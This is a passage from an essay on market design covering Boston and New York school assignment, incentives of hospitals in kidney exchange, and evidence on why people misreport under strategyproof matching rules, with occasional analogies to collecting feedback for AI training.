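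Top trading cycles is also strategyproof. Suppose a chain of arrows runs from some school to a girl, so she could have that school now by pointing to it. The chain stays in place until she leaves, because nobody in it can complete a loop without her. She can therefore try for her favorite first without losing her fallback.

The drawback is justified envy. Y has admitted A, although C wanted Y and has higher priority there. Whether C has a real complaint depends on what priorities are for. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues describe in *The Boston Public School Match* how they raised this with the Boston School Committee, asking whether anyone would mind if two students, each preferring the school in the other's walk zone, traded priorities. C can object if priority is an entitlement, but if it is only a way to ration seats, the trade helps two children and leaves C where C would have been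 anyway.

A community task force recommended top trading cycles, but the Boston School Committee voted for deferred acceptance in July 2005. Before the vote, the superintendent had questioned whether families should be able to trade a priority they held because of a sibling. Both rules were strategyproof, meaning that families couldn't gain by misreporting their preferences. The committee therefore had to make a judgment about fairness, as would any institution choosing among strategyproof rules.

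Pathak's timeline of reforms, which runs to 2018, lists one later change in Boston, the Home-Based Plan of 2013.

### New York before 2003

New York had no central match for most of its high schools. More than 90,000 students a year could each apply to up to five of more than 500 programs. Each program saw its applicants' full lists and decided whom to accept, reject or put on a waiting list. Students could keep one offer and one place on a waiting list. Programs with empty seats then mailed new offers, and the process stopped after a third round of letters.

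Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth report in *The New York City High School Match* that only about 50,000 students received an offer in the first round, and about 17,000 of them received several. A seat that one student turned down could go to another only in the next round, and there were too few rounds. About 30,000 students ended up at a school they had not listed, usually their local one.

Economists call this congestion. The short lists made it worse but weren't the main cause. *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) reran lists from the later system under each of the old restrictions. About a quarter of students had no place with five choices and unlimited rounds, compared with about half with twelve choices and three rounds.

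The old procedure also encouraged both students and schools to game it. Some programs considered only students who had ranked them first, and the city's directory advised applicants to "determine what your competition is for a seat". Schools hid seats from the central administration to fill them later with students they preferred. A deputy chancellor gave the example of a school with room for 100 new students that declared only 40 places.

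### The New York match

The hidden seats influenced the design. Unlike Boston's passive schools, New York's principals had preferences of their own and acted on them. Among students with low reading scores, some principals wanted the better readers and others wanted those with good attendance. The advisers concluded that New York resembled the residency match and that a stable matching would remove principals' main reason to withhold seats. In their design, students proposed to programs, and programs could no longer see where students had ranked them. As with hospitals, no stable mechanism could have made honest reporting safe for the schools as well.

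Local rules complicated the algorithm. Educational Option programs had to admit a fixed mix of strong, middling and weak readers, choosing half of their students themselves and taking the other half by lottery. The algorithm treated each of these programs as several smaller ones. They also had to admit any student with a reading score in the top 2 percent who ranked them first. The city couldn't drop this rule, which brought a feature of the Boston mechanism into the new match, because a top reader who preferred another school had to give up a guaranteed place to rank that school first.

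In its first year, the match placed more than 70,000 students at a school on their original list, over 20,000 more than the year before. Another 7,600 got places after submitting a new list of programs with vacancies. By the advisers' early count, the number of students who got none of the schools they had chosen fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000. About 5,100 students appealed, including about 300 who had been given their first choice, possibly because the preferences of 13-year-olds are not settled.

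### What the new match was worth

The 2017 study by Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues compares the last year of the old procedure with the first year of the new one, for students from the city's public middle schools:

| | Old procedure, 2002–03 | New match, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 70,358 | 66,921 |
| Placed in the main round | 48% | 82% |
| Placed in the supplementary round | 14% | 8% |
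| Placed by officials case by case | 37% | 11% |
| Average distance to assigned school | 3.36 miles | 4.05 miles |
| Left the city's public schools | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Enrolled at a different public school | 18.6% | 11.4% |

By this count, case-by-case placements fell by almost three-quarters. This is a smaller drop than the early figures implied, though the new total includes students who appealed. Students travelled further than before, because officials had usually placed them close to home. Even so, fewer left the school system or switched to another school, which suggests that families liked the new assignments better.

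The study measures the improvement by estimating students' preferences from the lists they submitted to the new match, assuming those lists were honest. A student who ranks a distant school above a nearby one considers it worth the extra travel, so the estimates can express satisfaction in miles. On this scale the average student gained 10.62 miles, far more than the 0.69 miles of added travel. That figure assumes students were also honest under the old procedure. If they had instead submitted the best possible lists given their chances of admission, the gain would be about 8.5 miles.

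These numbers can be compared with the gap in satisfaction between two hypothetical assignments, one that sends every student to the nearest school with room and one that maximizes the total satisfaction of all students. That gap averages 18.96 miles. The new match closes 80 percent of it, and the old procedure closed 35 percent at best. Giving up stability to allow every swap that helps some students and hurts none would add only 0.62 miles, or about 3 percent of the gap. If New York is any guide, Boston's choice between deferred acceptance and top trading cycles mattered more as a matter of principle than for the average child's satisfaction.

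The estimates suggest that coordinating offers was worth more than 8 miles, while honest students under the old procedure lost about 2 miles on average by not ranking schools strategically. New York is therefore stronger evidence for putting all offers through one match than for strategyproofness. AI developers already collect their annotators' judgments in one place, so the gain from coordinating offers has no obvious counterpart for them.

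Every group of students in the study gained on average, but some gained much more than others. Students with low math scores gained 10.61 miles, and those with high scores gained 8.85. White students gained 15.46 miles and Black students 8.97, largely because the biggest improvement, 22.62 miles, was on Staten Island, where the old procedure had worked especially badly.

Graduation rates rose by nearly 10 percent among the students most likely to have needed case-by-case placement under the old procedure. A comparison of two years can't fully separate the effect of the match from other changes, such as the dozens of small high schools New York was opening at the time. But test scores and graduation rates improved most for the students who stood to gain most from the match, which makes the match a likelier cause.

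### The cap on lists and the rules today

The new match limited each list to 12 programs, and more than 22,000 students used all 12 in the first year. A cap weakens strategyproofness. Suppose the students in the original example could list only two schools each. Under deferred acceptance, C's honest list is Y and then X. Both reject C, who ends up with nothing, although Z has a free seat. C would do better to list Z instead of X. The cap doesn't affect students who want 12 programs or fewer. Those who want more can still safely rank the programs they list in their true order, but they risk leaving out one that would have admitted them.

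The welfare estimates depend on honest lists. Students were more likely to get the last program on their list than the one before it, which could mean they had added a safe option at the end. But honest families who stopped at their neighborhood school would produce the same pattern. When the study excluded students with full lists, the new match still covered more than three-quarters of the distance between the two imaginary assignments, so the cap on list length probably didn't distort the main result much.

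A cap on list length also does less damage than the Boston mechanism. Pathak calls rule A more manipulable than rule B if someone can gain by misreporting under A in every case where someone can under B, and in at least one case where nobody can under B. Until 2009, Chicago's selective high schools used a version of the Boston mechanism that let students list up to four schools. The replacement let students choose in order of test score but kept the limit of four. By this definition, the old rule was more manipulable, though neither was strategyproof.

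New York removed its 12-program cap on applicants' lists in the fall of 2024. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC middle and high school admissions are changing* (2024), about 38 percent of applicants had been listing the full 12. In the last round before the change, about 77 percent got one of their top three choices, and just over 3,000 of nearly 71,000 applicants got no offer from any program on their list. NYC Public Schools' official guide, *High School*, now tells applicants there is "no better strategy" than listing 12 or more programs in true order of preference.

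The same guide and Zimmer's *The high school hunt* (2026) recommend a balanced list that includes some programs in lower demand. Families can follow this advice and still rank honestly, because a safe program at the bottom of an unlimited list can't hurt a student's chances at the programs above it. But finding those programs takes time. Since 2024 the city has offered a tool that rates an applicant's chances at each program as high, medium or low. This helps families decide which programs to look into, whereas under the Boston mechanism it would have helped them decide which to rank first.

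Gould (2026), in *'Hunger Games' vs. 'hidden gems'*, describes a Brooklyn mother who had toured 27 high schools in six weeks by mid-November. Her daughter's lottery number put her behind 86 percent of applicants. Each student has one number for all the programs that admit at random, so a bad draw lowers her chances at every one. The mother said she used to start with what she wanted in a school, but now started with which schools would take her daughter.

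## Kidney exchange and the incentives of hospitals

Families in Boston gamed the school assignment rule by changing their lists. Patients in a kidney exchange have little to gain from misreporting, but their hospitals can gain by choosing which patients to submit. Many hospitals withhold the patients who are easy to match and submit only the rest. Exchanges have still saved many lives, but this withholding and the cost of taking part appear to have prevented hundreds of transplants a year.

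A transplant is the best treatment for kidney failure, and a healthy person can donate one kidney and live well with the other. But almost every country bans payment for kidneys, and far too few people donate. In 2024, 3,743 adults died on the US waiting list, and another 4,901 left it because they had become too sick for a transplant (Lentine, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*).

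### Cycles and chains

Many patients have a willing donor whose kidney they would reject. One reason is that a patient can't accept a kidney with a blood-type antigen her own blood lacks. Type A blood has the A antigen, type B has the B antigen, AB has both and O has neither, so a type O donor is compatible by blood type with any patient, but a type O patient needs a type O donor. A patient may also have antibodies against proteins in the donor's tissue, and some patients have them against more than 90 percent of donors.

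Kidney exchange lets these patients trade donors. Suppose Maria can't donate to her husband and Tom can't donate to his sister. If Maria's kidney suits Tom's sister and Tom's suits Maria's husband, a two-way swap treats both patients. In a longer cycle, each donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and the last donor gives to the patient in the first. Surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time because otherwise a donor could back out once her own partner had a kidney, and another pair would have given a kidney without receiving one.

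A chain starts with an unpaired donor, someone willing to give a kidney to a stranger. She gives to the patient in one pair, that patient's donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on, until the last donor gives to somebody on the waiting list who has no donor. Every pair in a chain can receive a kidney before giving one, so the operations can take place months apart. If a donor backs out, patients further along lose their planned transplants, but their own donors still have both kidneys and can enter another exchange. Donors rarely back out, according to *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019).

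### What surgeons' constraints changed

The idea of kidney exchange dates from 1986, and a Rhode Island hospital performed the first American swap in 2001. Two years later, Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver circulated a plan for a much larger exchange, which they published in 2004. They based it largely on top trading cycles, the procedure Boston later considered for its schools, but patients would trade donors instead of priorities. A loop of trades could include any number of patient-donor pairs.

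Roth recalls sending the plan to transplant surgeons and hearing back from only one, Frank Delmonico. With the economists' help, Delmonico and his colleagues started the New England Program for Kidney Exchange, but they weren't yet prepared to go beyond two-way swaps. Even a two-way swap needs four surgical teams at once, and a three-way cycle needs six. Each of New England's fourteen transplant centers also had a usual day for living-donor transplants. When two centers wanted to swap, one of them often had to operate on a different day and ask other surgeons to move their patients.

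The two-way limit rules out some transplants. Suppose donor 1 can give only to patient 2, donor 2 only to patient 3, and donor 3 only to patient 1. All three patients would get kidneys in a three-way cycle, but no two-way swap is possible. The economists designed a simpler, pairwise system anyway, and the program started with it. Three-way cycles became practical once the surgeons had more experience.

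Chains relaxed the constraint much further. A chain doesn't have to close, so it can reach patients who would almost never fit into a two-way or three-way cycle. The Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation organized the first non-simultaneous chain, which began in 2007 (Roth, 2026, *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary*). An early non-simultaneous chain produced ten transplants in eight months. The New England program never adopted such chains, and it stopped organizing exchanges in 2011 after only 83 transplants. At the National Kidney Registry, the largest American platform, chains came to account for about 90 percent of transplants, although most chains included only four or five transplants.

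The top trading cycles in the 2004 plan would have given each patient the best kidney she could trade for. The large platforms instead look for the set of exchanges that produces the most transplants, with some extra weight for patients and donors who are hard to match. Patients and their doctors can set minimum standards for a donor and refuse a proposed kidney, but nobody submits a ranked list. A platform depends mostly on medical data and the decision to enter a pair, and hospitals largely control both.

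### Why hospitals hold pairs back

Two patient-donor pairs are linked if each pair's donor can give to the other pair's patient. For simplicity, this example allows only two-way swaps. Hospital A has pairs a1 and a2, hospital B has pair b1, and the links are a1–a2 and a2–b1. If A arranges the swap between a1 and a2 itself, it treats two patients. If A submits both pairs, the exchange can choose either swap, since each produces two transplants. A treats only one patient if the exchange chooses a2–b1. A hospital that wants the best for its own patients will therefore hold both pairs back.

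This doesn't change the total, which is two transplants either way. But suppose the links are b1–a1, a1–a2 and a2–b2. With all four pairs in the pool, the exchange can swap b1 with a1 and a2 with b2, and four patients get kidneys. If A has already swapped a1 with a2, b1 and b2 have nobody to trade with, and only two patients get kidneys. A gains nothing by matching its own pairs first here, but it can't see the other hospitals' pairs, so it doesn't know which of the two situations it is in.

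In this setting a hospital's report is the set of pairs it submits, and an honest hospital submits all of them. No mechanism can be strategyproof for hospitals and also find the most transplants every time. Seven pairs, linked in a line and belonging to hospitals A, B and C, are enough to prove it:

b1 – a1 – a2 – c1 – b2 – b3 – a3

Every possible swap uses exactly one of b1, a2, b2 and a3, and at most three swaps can happen together, so at least one of those four pairs is left unmatched. If that pair belongs to A, A can swap a1 with a2 itself and submit only a3. The exchange can then get four transplants from the remaining pairs only by swapping c1 with b2 and b3 with a3, so all three of A's patients get kidneys. If the unmatched pair belongs to B, B can likewise get kidneys for all three of its patients by swapping b2 with b3 itself and submitting only b1.

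A strategyproof mechanism would have to make this trick pointless. It would have to leave a3 untreated when A submits a3 alone, or b1 untreated when B submits b1 alone. It would then arrange one swap where two were possible, so such a mechanism must sometimes lose half the possible transplants. Choosing by lottery can reduce the worst loss, but not below a quarter of them.

Itai Ashlagi and Roth proposed a more modest safeguard in 2014. Their mechanism considers only exchanges that treat every patient a hospital could have treated on its own. In the three-pair example this forces the choice of a1–a2, and in the four-pair example it still allows all four transplants, so A can safely submit all its pairs in both. On the line of seven, the safeguard alone isn't enough, because the exchange would still have to leave out b1 or a3, and the hospital whose pair was left out could gain by withholding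 pairs. Agarwal and colleagues, who include Ashlagi, raise the practical objection that the proposal assumes a fixed pool, whereas real patients and donors arrive and leave all the time.

AI developers who buy judgments through contracting firms could have a problem similar to the one kidney exchanges have with hospitals. Even if a mechanism makes it safe for each annotator to answer honestly, the firm can still choose which annotators' work to pass on.

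### How many transplants this costs

Agarwal and colleagues measured how common internal matching was by combining official records of US kidney transplants from January 2008 to early December 2014 with private records from the three largest exchange platforms. The official records didn't show which platform had arranged a transplant, and all the records were anonymous, so the economists used details such as blood type, tissue type, date and place to link about 94 percent of the platforms' transplants to the official records. They found that 62 percent of all exchange transplants were between a patient and donor at the same hospital and were not arranged by any of the three platforms.

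These internal exchanges used donors less well. In 22.8 percent of cases, a type O donor's kidney went to a patient with another blood type, compared with 6.5 percent at the National Kidney Registry. That usually wastes a scarce donor, because type O patients can only take type O kidneys. It can make sense when a patient's antibodies rule out nearly every donor, which was true of about half of the registry's cases but almost none of the hospitals'.

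Agarwal and colleagues trace the inefficiency to two sources. One is the way platforms reward hospitals. The reward for submitting a pair is, in effect, the chance that the hospital's patient receives a kidney, which is only weakly related to how much the pair helps everyone else. For example, a type A patient may have a type O donor who is incompatible only because of her antibodies. Her donor can give to a type O patient, whose type A donor can give to her. In a simple model with only these two blood types, adding her pair to a large pool produces two more transplants, while adding another type O patient with a type A donor produces none because many such pairs are already waiting.

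The economists then estimated these effects with a detailed simulation of the registry. The two kinds of pair in the table are those whose patients have few antibodies:

| What the hospital submits | Chance of a match | Additional transplants made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired type O donor | 93% | 1.74 |
| Easily matched pair, such as a type A patient with a type O donor | 80% | 1.34 |
| Hard-to-match pair, such as a type O patient with a type A donor | 36% | 0.05 |

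A hospital with two easily matched pairs can often swap donors between them internally and be sure of two transplants. If it submits the pairs, it can expect only 1.6 transplants for its own patients, although the platform as a whole would gain almost three. Even a hospital that cares only about its patients will therefore keep such pairs to itself.

The other source is cost. Hospitals pay for extra tests, staff to coordinate with other hospitals, and platform fees, which at the registry came to about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant. A transplant is worth more than $1 million to society, including the patient's health and the savings on dialysis, but it brings the hospital only $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue and much less in profit. Suppose submitting a pair costs $10,000 and the hospital values a transplant at $50,000. The cost is then a fifth of a transplant's value to the hospital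 but less than a hundredth of its value to society.

Small hospitals provide the best evidence that cost matters. Only about 30 percent of hospitals with around 50 kidney transplants a year used the registry, compared with about 80 percent of those with around 250. If hospitals were only trying to treat as many of their own patients as possible, small ones should have been the most eager to join, because they are the least likely to find matches internally. Participation also varied a lot among large hospitals. Of the five that did more than 300 transplants a year, two arranged over three-quarters of their exchanges through the registry, and one didn't use it at all.

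To estimate the total loss, Agarwal and colleagues ran their simulation of the registry at different sizes. It produced 0.51 transplants per donor at the registry's actual size, about 0.42 at the size of the largest single-hospital program, and only 0.16 at the size of the median hospital. If every exchange in the country had been as efficient as the registry, there would have been about 500 more transplants a year, on top of roughly 800. This assumes that hospitals' own pools of patients and donors resemble the registry's, and that hospitals matching internally do so separately from the platforms. After testing these assumptions, the economists chose 240 as a cautious lower estimate. They therefore estimate that remedies could raise the number of exchange transplants by 30 to 63 percent.

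That range measures the whole loss from matching in small pools, and better incentives would recover only part of it. Correcting the platforms' rewards would add between 55 and 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond, which couldn't be determined from the data. So even by the cautious estimate of the total, half or more of the loss probably comes from hospitals' costs and other motives. Small hospitals would still have little reason to join a mechanism that removed every reason to hide pairs.

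The simulation also qualifies the lesson Delegation Risk Framework draws from kidney exchange, that one large pool works better than many small ones. Doubling the registry's size would raise its output only from 0.51 to about 0.55 transplants per donor. Two or three big platforms would do almost as well as one, and competition between them might encourage new ideas such as the non-simultaneous chain.

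### Points, subsidies and mandates

Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms keep a points account for each hospital. A hospital loses a point whenever one of its patients gets a kidney, and it earns points for the pairs and unpaired donors it submits, according to how many additional transplants they make possible. The platform arranges as many transplants as it can without letting any hospital's balance fall below a limit. It awards points only after a transplant, because points for submission alone would encourage hospitals to enter people who did not intend to go through with it. To compensate for the risk that no match is found, it divides the number of additional transplants expected from a submission by the chance of a match. An unpaired type O donor would earn a hospital 1.74 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.9 points.

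Such a system can work without money because platforms always have more type O patients with type A donors than they can treat. By choosing which of these patients to treat, a platform can move a transplant from one hospital to another without lowering the total. But giving hospitals the same credit for every pair, as Hajaj and colleagues proposed in 2015, would still undervalue the pairs that help most.

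Points bring a hospital's interest closer to everyone's over many transplants, but they don't make a mechanism strictly strategyproof, because submitting a particular pair on a particular day may not be the hospital's best choice. Research on similar token systems suggests that they work well, if not perfectly, when participants are patient and deal with one another often. Somebody also has to decide how far a hospital's balance may fall and how often to revise the point values. Frequent revisions keep the values accurate but make the system harder for hospitals to follow. When Agarwal and colleagues wrote, most platforms rewarded a hospital for an unpaired donor by treating one of its patients who had no donor, and the registry had begun to experiment with broader rewards.

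Since points can't cover hospitals' costs, the economists would combine them with subsidies from Medicare and private insurers. Hospitals also used to charge one another very different amounts for removing a donor's kidney, but Roth says standard charges had already largely overcome that obstacle.

The alternative is to require hospitals to take part, as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands do. A mandate could capture most of the gain if every hospital complied, but it could backfire. Suppose a platform can treat half the pairs it receives, and a hospital that values a transplant at $50,000 can treat 30 percent of its pairs internally. If participation is voluntary, the hospital submits its pairs when doing so costs less than $10,000 each. If the law bans internal exchange, it submits them at any cost up to $25,000. Above that, it stops doing exchanges, and the patients it would have treated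 internally get no transplant through exchange. Hospitals could also evade a ban by reporting swaps as direct donations.

In a summary of their research for VoxEU, an economics site, the same economists write that most European countries with a national platform require full participation and don't have the American free-riding problem. But when groups of countries such as Italy, Spain and Portugal tried to combine their platforms, each country, like American hospitals, shared only the patients and donors it couldn't match at home, and the results were poor.

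### Recent figures and reforms

According to Lentine and colleagues, American surgeons performed 6,419 kidney transplants from living donors in 2024, and 23.4 percent of these, or about 1,500, came through exchanges. The National Kidney Registry, which evidently counts differently, reports 1,744 that year for its platform alone. Roth believes the official figures for paired donation leave out the unpaired donors who start chains, of whom there are now hundreds a year. That could explain part of the gap, and why the share of exchanges is nearer 30 percent in some accounts.

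The estimates from 2019 also look dated because the registry has grown. In 2014 it arranged about a third of roughly 800 exchange transplants. Even allowing for the difference in counting, it must now arrange a much larger share, so hospitals probably match far fewer than 62 percent internally, and the remaining loss may be smaller than 30 percent. *Kidney Transplants Drop Amid Increased Organ Donation Oversight* (Stieber, 2026) reports 28,377 US kidney transplants of all kinds in 2025, 116 fewer than the year before, although the number from living donors rose.

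Recent federal reforms have dealt with payment more than with the rules of exchange. In July 2025 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year payment model for kidney transplant hospitals, which is mandatory for the hospitals it covers. If the model makes each additional transplant worth more to a hospital, the cost of joining a platform should deter hospitals less. It wouldn't stop a hospital from keeping its easiest-to-match pairs, since a transplant from an internal swap would presumably count for as much as any other. In July 2026 HRSA, the agency that oversees the transplant system, proposed changes to who qualifies for a program that reimburses living donors, which may bring in more donors but doesn't pay hospitals to share them (HRSA, 2026). The National Kidney Foundation's *Living Donation Business Case Toolkit* still includes a section to help hospitals estimate the financial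 gain from joining an outside exchange.

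## Whether people report honestly when honesty is their best strategy

Hospitals withhold pairs from kidney exchanges because the rules reward them for it. Deferred acceptance doesn't reward students or families for misreporting, so anyone who understood it and wanted the best result would submit an honest list. But studies of real matches and laboratory experiments have usually found that a fifth or more of participants misreport. Many of these misreports are harmless, but they mean a strategyproof mechanism can still receive false data.

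### Medical students and psychology applicants

Researchers can seldom tell from a real preference list whether it is honest, as the economists found in Boston. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided this problem by giving medical students a second match in which everyone's preferences were known. Twenty-five US medical schools forwarded an invitation to take part in early 2017 to about 3,300 graduating students, who had just submitted their lists to the real residency match and didn't yet know the results. The analysis covers 1,714 of them.

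Each student competed against 49 simulated applicants for places at five imaginary programs with ten positions each. A place at the best program earned a $50 gift card, and the others earned $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. Students who didn't match got $5. Each student received a random test score that influenced how the programs ranked her. Everyone had some chance at every program, so the best strategy was to list all five in order of value.

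Of the 1,714 students, 399 (23.3 percent) misreported their preferences in the exercise. About two-thirds of these listed all five programs but in the wrong order, and most of the rest left programs out. The students had used the same kind of algorithm only days before, in the real match that would decide their careers. Those who said they had misreported in the real match were more likely to misreport in the exercise (33.0 percent, against 22.6 percent of the others), so the misreporting was probably not just carelessness with a survey.

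There is direct evidence from a real match in Israel, where most graduate programs in psychology have admitted students through a version of deferred acceptance since 2014. Some programs offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately. The scholarships are prestigious and come with no obligations, and the organizers keep the lists secret, so an applicant who ranks the unfunded place higher, or leaves out the funded one, has almost certainly misreported.

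Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found this mistake in 130 of the 672 lists (19.3 percent) where they could have detected it. Of the 289 lists that included several programs with a scholarship option, 24 put the scholarship first at one program but not at another. Some applicants may not want scholarships, but this pattern is hard to explain by any consistent attitude to funding. The organizers had told applicants in every email and letter that a false list could only hurt them.

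Surveys give lower figures, partly because people don't always admit to misreporting. Of 53 Israeli applicants who had made the obvious mistake and were surveyed by telephone, only 29 acknowledged it. When Rees-Jones surveyed students at 23 US medical schools for *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, 17 percent said the list they submitted didn't reflect their true preferences. Only 5 percent gave strategic reasons. Some of the others mentioned family or location, which may have been part of their true preferences.

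### Experiments on school choice

Chen and Sönmez (2006) ran the best-known laboratory test of school assignment, with 432 places for students at the University of Michigan. In each session, 36 students competed for 36 seats at seven imaginary schools, using one of three mechanisms. Each student had priority at a district school and earned more for a seat at a school higher in her assigned preferences. She knew her own payoffs but not anyone else's. In one setting, the preferences reflected school quality and distance, and in the other they were random. The table shows the share of students who reported honestly:

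| Setting | Deferred acceptance | Top trading cycles | Boston mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and distance | 72% | 50% | 14% |
| Random preferences | 56% | 43% | 28% |

The comparison slightly favors the two strategyproof rules, because under those Chen and Sönmez ignored everything a student listed below her district school, which couldn't affect her result. Under the Boston mechanism, they usually required the whole list to be honest. But students did behave differently under the Boston mechanism. In the setting based on quality and distance, about 75 percent of them ranked their district school above its true place in their preferences, compared with about 8 percent under deferred acceptance.

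The experiment also confirms that stated first choices can be misleading. Under the Boston mechanism, 70.8 percent of students got the school they ranked first, but only 28.5 percent got the one they wanted most.

Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles are both strategyproof, so strategyproofness doesn't explain why students were more honest under deferred acceptance. In *School choice under complete information*, Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016) repeated the test with students who knew everyone's preferences, and this time students were more honest under top trading cycles. The amount of information people have can evidently change which of two strategyproof rules produces more honesty.

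In later experiments, the share of participants who reported honestly under deferred acceptance ranged from 16 percent to more than 90 percent, according to *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026). The paper's experiment was the first to test parents, who make these decisions in real life. In it, 324 parents and 216 students took part in groups of 18 competing for 18 seats. Only 26 percent of the parents and 22 percent of the students reported honestly under deferred acceptance, although 88 percent of participants passed a quiz on the rules.

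Most experiments have found much more misreporting under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance, but a large recent one did not. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), which had 1,022 participants, the honesty rates under the two mechanisms were 28 and 29 percent. A list counted as honest only if it matched the participant's preferences exactly, so some of the misreports may have been changes that couldn't have affected the outcome. Allowing appeals raised honesty under the Boston mechanism by about 11 percentage points.

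### Which misreports are costly

Under deferred acceptance, a false list hurts an applicant only if it makes her miss a better place that she could have got. Weak applicants have few places open to them whatever they list, and they also misreport more often, so many false lists do no harm.

The Israeli match fits this pattern. When Hassidim and colleagues moved the funded place just above the unfunded one on the 130 false lists, they found that only 3 applicants would have gained a scholarship. Moving it to the top of the list raised the number to 10. These counts exclude mistakes the researchers could not see, such as leaving out a favorite program, which may have hurt applicants more.

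Misreporting seems to have cost students more in the American exercise. Students who submitted false lists earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for those who submitted honest ones. Part of this gap reflects the random test scores, because students with low scores misreported more and earned less whether or not they misreported. But honest students earned more across the range of scores, and the difference was greatest among those with high scores, who had the most to lose. Women were 8 percentage points more likely than men to misreport, so a rule meant to treat everyone equally slightly favored men.

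In the experiment with parents, misreporting under deferred acceptance never helped anyone who tried it and rarely changed anyone's result. Freer and colleagues compared it with two rules that aren't strategyproof, under which significantly more misreports affected the person who made them. They conclude that deferred acceptance protects families by removing any gain from misreporting and by making most misreports harmless. The second protection may matter more in practice, since so many parents tried to game the rule anyway. Strategyproofness guarantees only the first, so a developer who chose a strategyproof rule for combining AI feedback would have to check for the second separately.

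### Why people misreport

Israeli applicants who misreported their preferences most often explained that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve them. In a 2014 survey, 18 percent said it was strategically better to rank programs higher if they were more likely to get in, even though the wording of the question ruled this out. Their reasoning would make sense under the Boston mechanism, so these applicants seem to have misunderstood the rule they were using.

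A laboratory experiment by Shengwu Li helps to show that poor prospects cause misreporting. Groups of four students ranked four cash prizes, and a computer gave each student in turn the highest-ranked prize still available. The order depended mostly on a random score that each student knew in advance. Students submitted false rankings 29 percent of the time. Hassidim and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that students with the lowest score were about 37 percentage points more likely to submit a false ranking than those with the highest. A false ranking cost 21 cents on average, and students earned about 64 cents a round.

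The evidence is mixed on whether more intelligent people report more honestly. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, 2017), a review of matches in several countries, links misreporting to lower cognitive ability and to expecting strong competition. The American medical students who scored higher on a reasoning test also reported more honestly. But in the experiment with parents, people who scored higher on a similar test misreported more, perhaps because they were more inclined to look for a clever strategy.

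There is only weak evidence that distrust of the organizers also leads people to misreport. Among the medical students, 97.3 percent trusted the National Resident Matching Program to run the algorithm honestly. They were not significantly more truthful than the rest, though the rest were too few for a reliable comparison. Most students distrusted other applicants' lists, but this did not affect how truthful their own were. The residency match had been running for 65 years by then, so distrust might matter more in a new system for collecting AI feedback.

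Some people may also misreport to avoid disappointment. An applicant who ranks a long shot first gets her hopes up and feels the loss if it rejects her. If she dislikes this enough, she may prefer to start her list with a program she expects to get into. Her false list isn't a mistake, because she cares about more than which program she gets into, and deferred acceptance isn't really strategyproof for her.

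Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues (2022) tested this theory in an experiment. As the theory predicts, people misreported more when competition was stronger, and the common misreports were the ones it implies. People also misreported less when they received offers step by step instead of ranking everything in advance. But in the step-by-step version the schools make the offers, which favors schools over students.

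Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked half of their students to name the program they expected to get, then reminded them of the answer just before they submitted their lists. They found no difference in honesty between these students and the rest. The test seems too weak to rule out an effect of expectations on honesty, because students could easily form expectations without a reminder.

### Obviously strategyproof mechanisms

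If misunderstanding is a large part of the problem, a mechanism might help if it makes it easier for participants to see that honesty is safe. In 2017 Li proposed a stricter standard than strategyproofness, called obvious strategyproofness. A mechanism meets this standard if, at any point where a participant might first depart from honesty, the worst result she could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best she could get by departing.

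Li's prize game shows the difference. Suppose the four students take turns picking a prize. Each student gets whichever prize she picks, so it is obvious that she does best by honestly picking her favorite.

If the students instead submit rankings in advance, honesty leads to the same results, but it is harder to see that it is safe. A student's place in the order doesn't depend on her ranking, so she has to compare an honest ranking with a false one separately for each place she might have and for everything the others might choose. If she compares them across different places, the false one can look better, because an honest ranking could get her the worst prize if she comes last, while a false one could get her second-favorite prize if she comes first. In Li's experiment, students made far fewer mistakes when they took turns.

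Deferred acceptance has the same difficulty. Ana, the student in the residency example who likes Lakeside best, might get only her last choice with an honest list if the other two hospitals reject her. With a false list headed by City, she might get City. Asking her to apply to one hospital at a time doesn't solve the problem, because Lakeside could hold her application and drop her later. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that, in general, no way of running a stable matching procedure is obviously strategyproof for applicants. One exception is when every school ranks students in the same order, for example by exam score. Deferred acceptance then gives the same result as letting students choose in that order, which is obviously strategyproof.

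### Explaining that honesty is safe

An authority that wants stable matchings therefore usually has to explain why honesty is safe. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) shows how to do this with menus. To find an applicant's menu under deferred acceptance, the organizer runs the version in which hospitals make the offers, leaving her out. Her menu is every hospital that would prefer her to what it got in that run. She receives her highest-ranked hospital on the menu.

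In the residency example, running the match without Ben places Ana at City and Chloe at Lakeside and leaves Valley empty. City and Lakeside prefer those students to Ben, so his menu contains only Valley. The calculation didn't use his list, so he can see that changing it wouldn't have helped.

*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such descriptions help people understand that honesty is their best strategy and act on it. The 542 participants, some online and some at Cornell University, each received one of five descriptions, with training. They then ranked four prizes in each of ten rounds against computerized opponents and answered 18 questions about whether misreporting could help. None of the descriptions told them what strategy to use.

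| Description | Average score on strategyproofness test | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Usual account of how deferred acceptance works | 56% | 56% |
| Full menu calculation | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategyproofness | 62% | 53% |
| Menu idea without the calculation | 71% | 59% |

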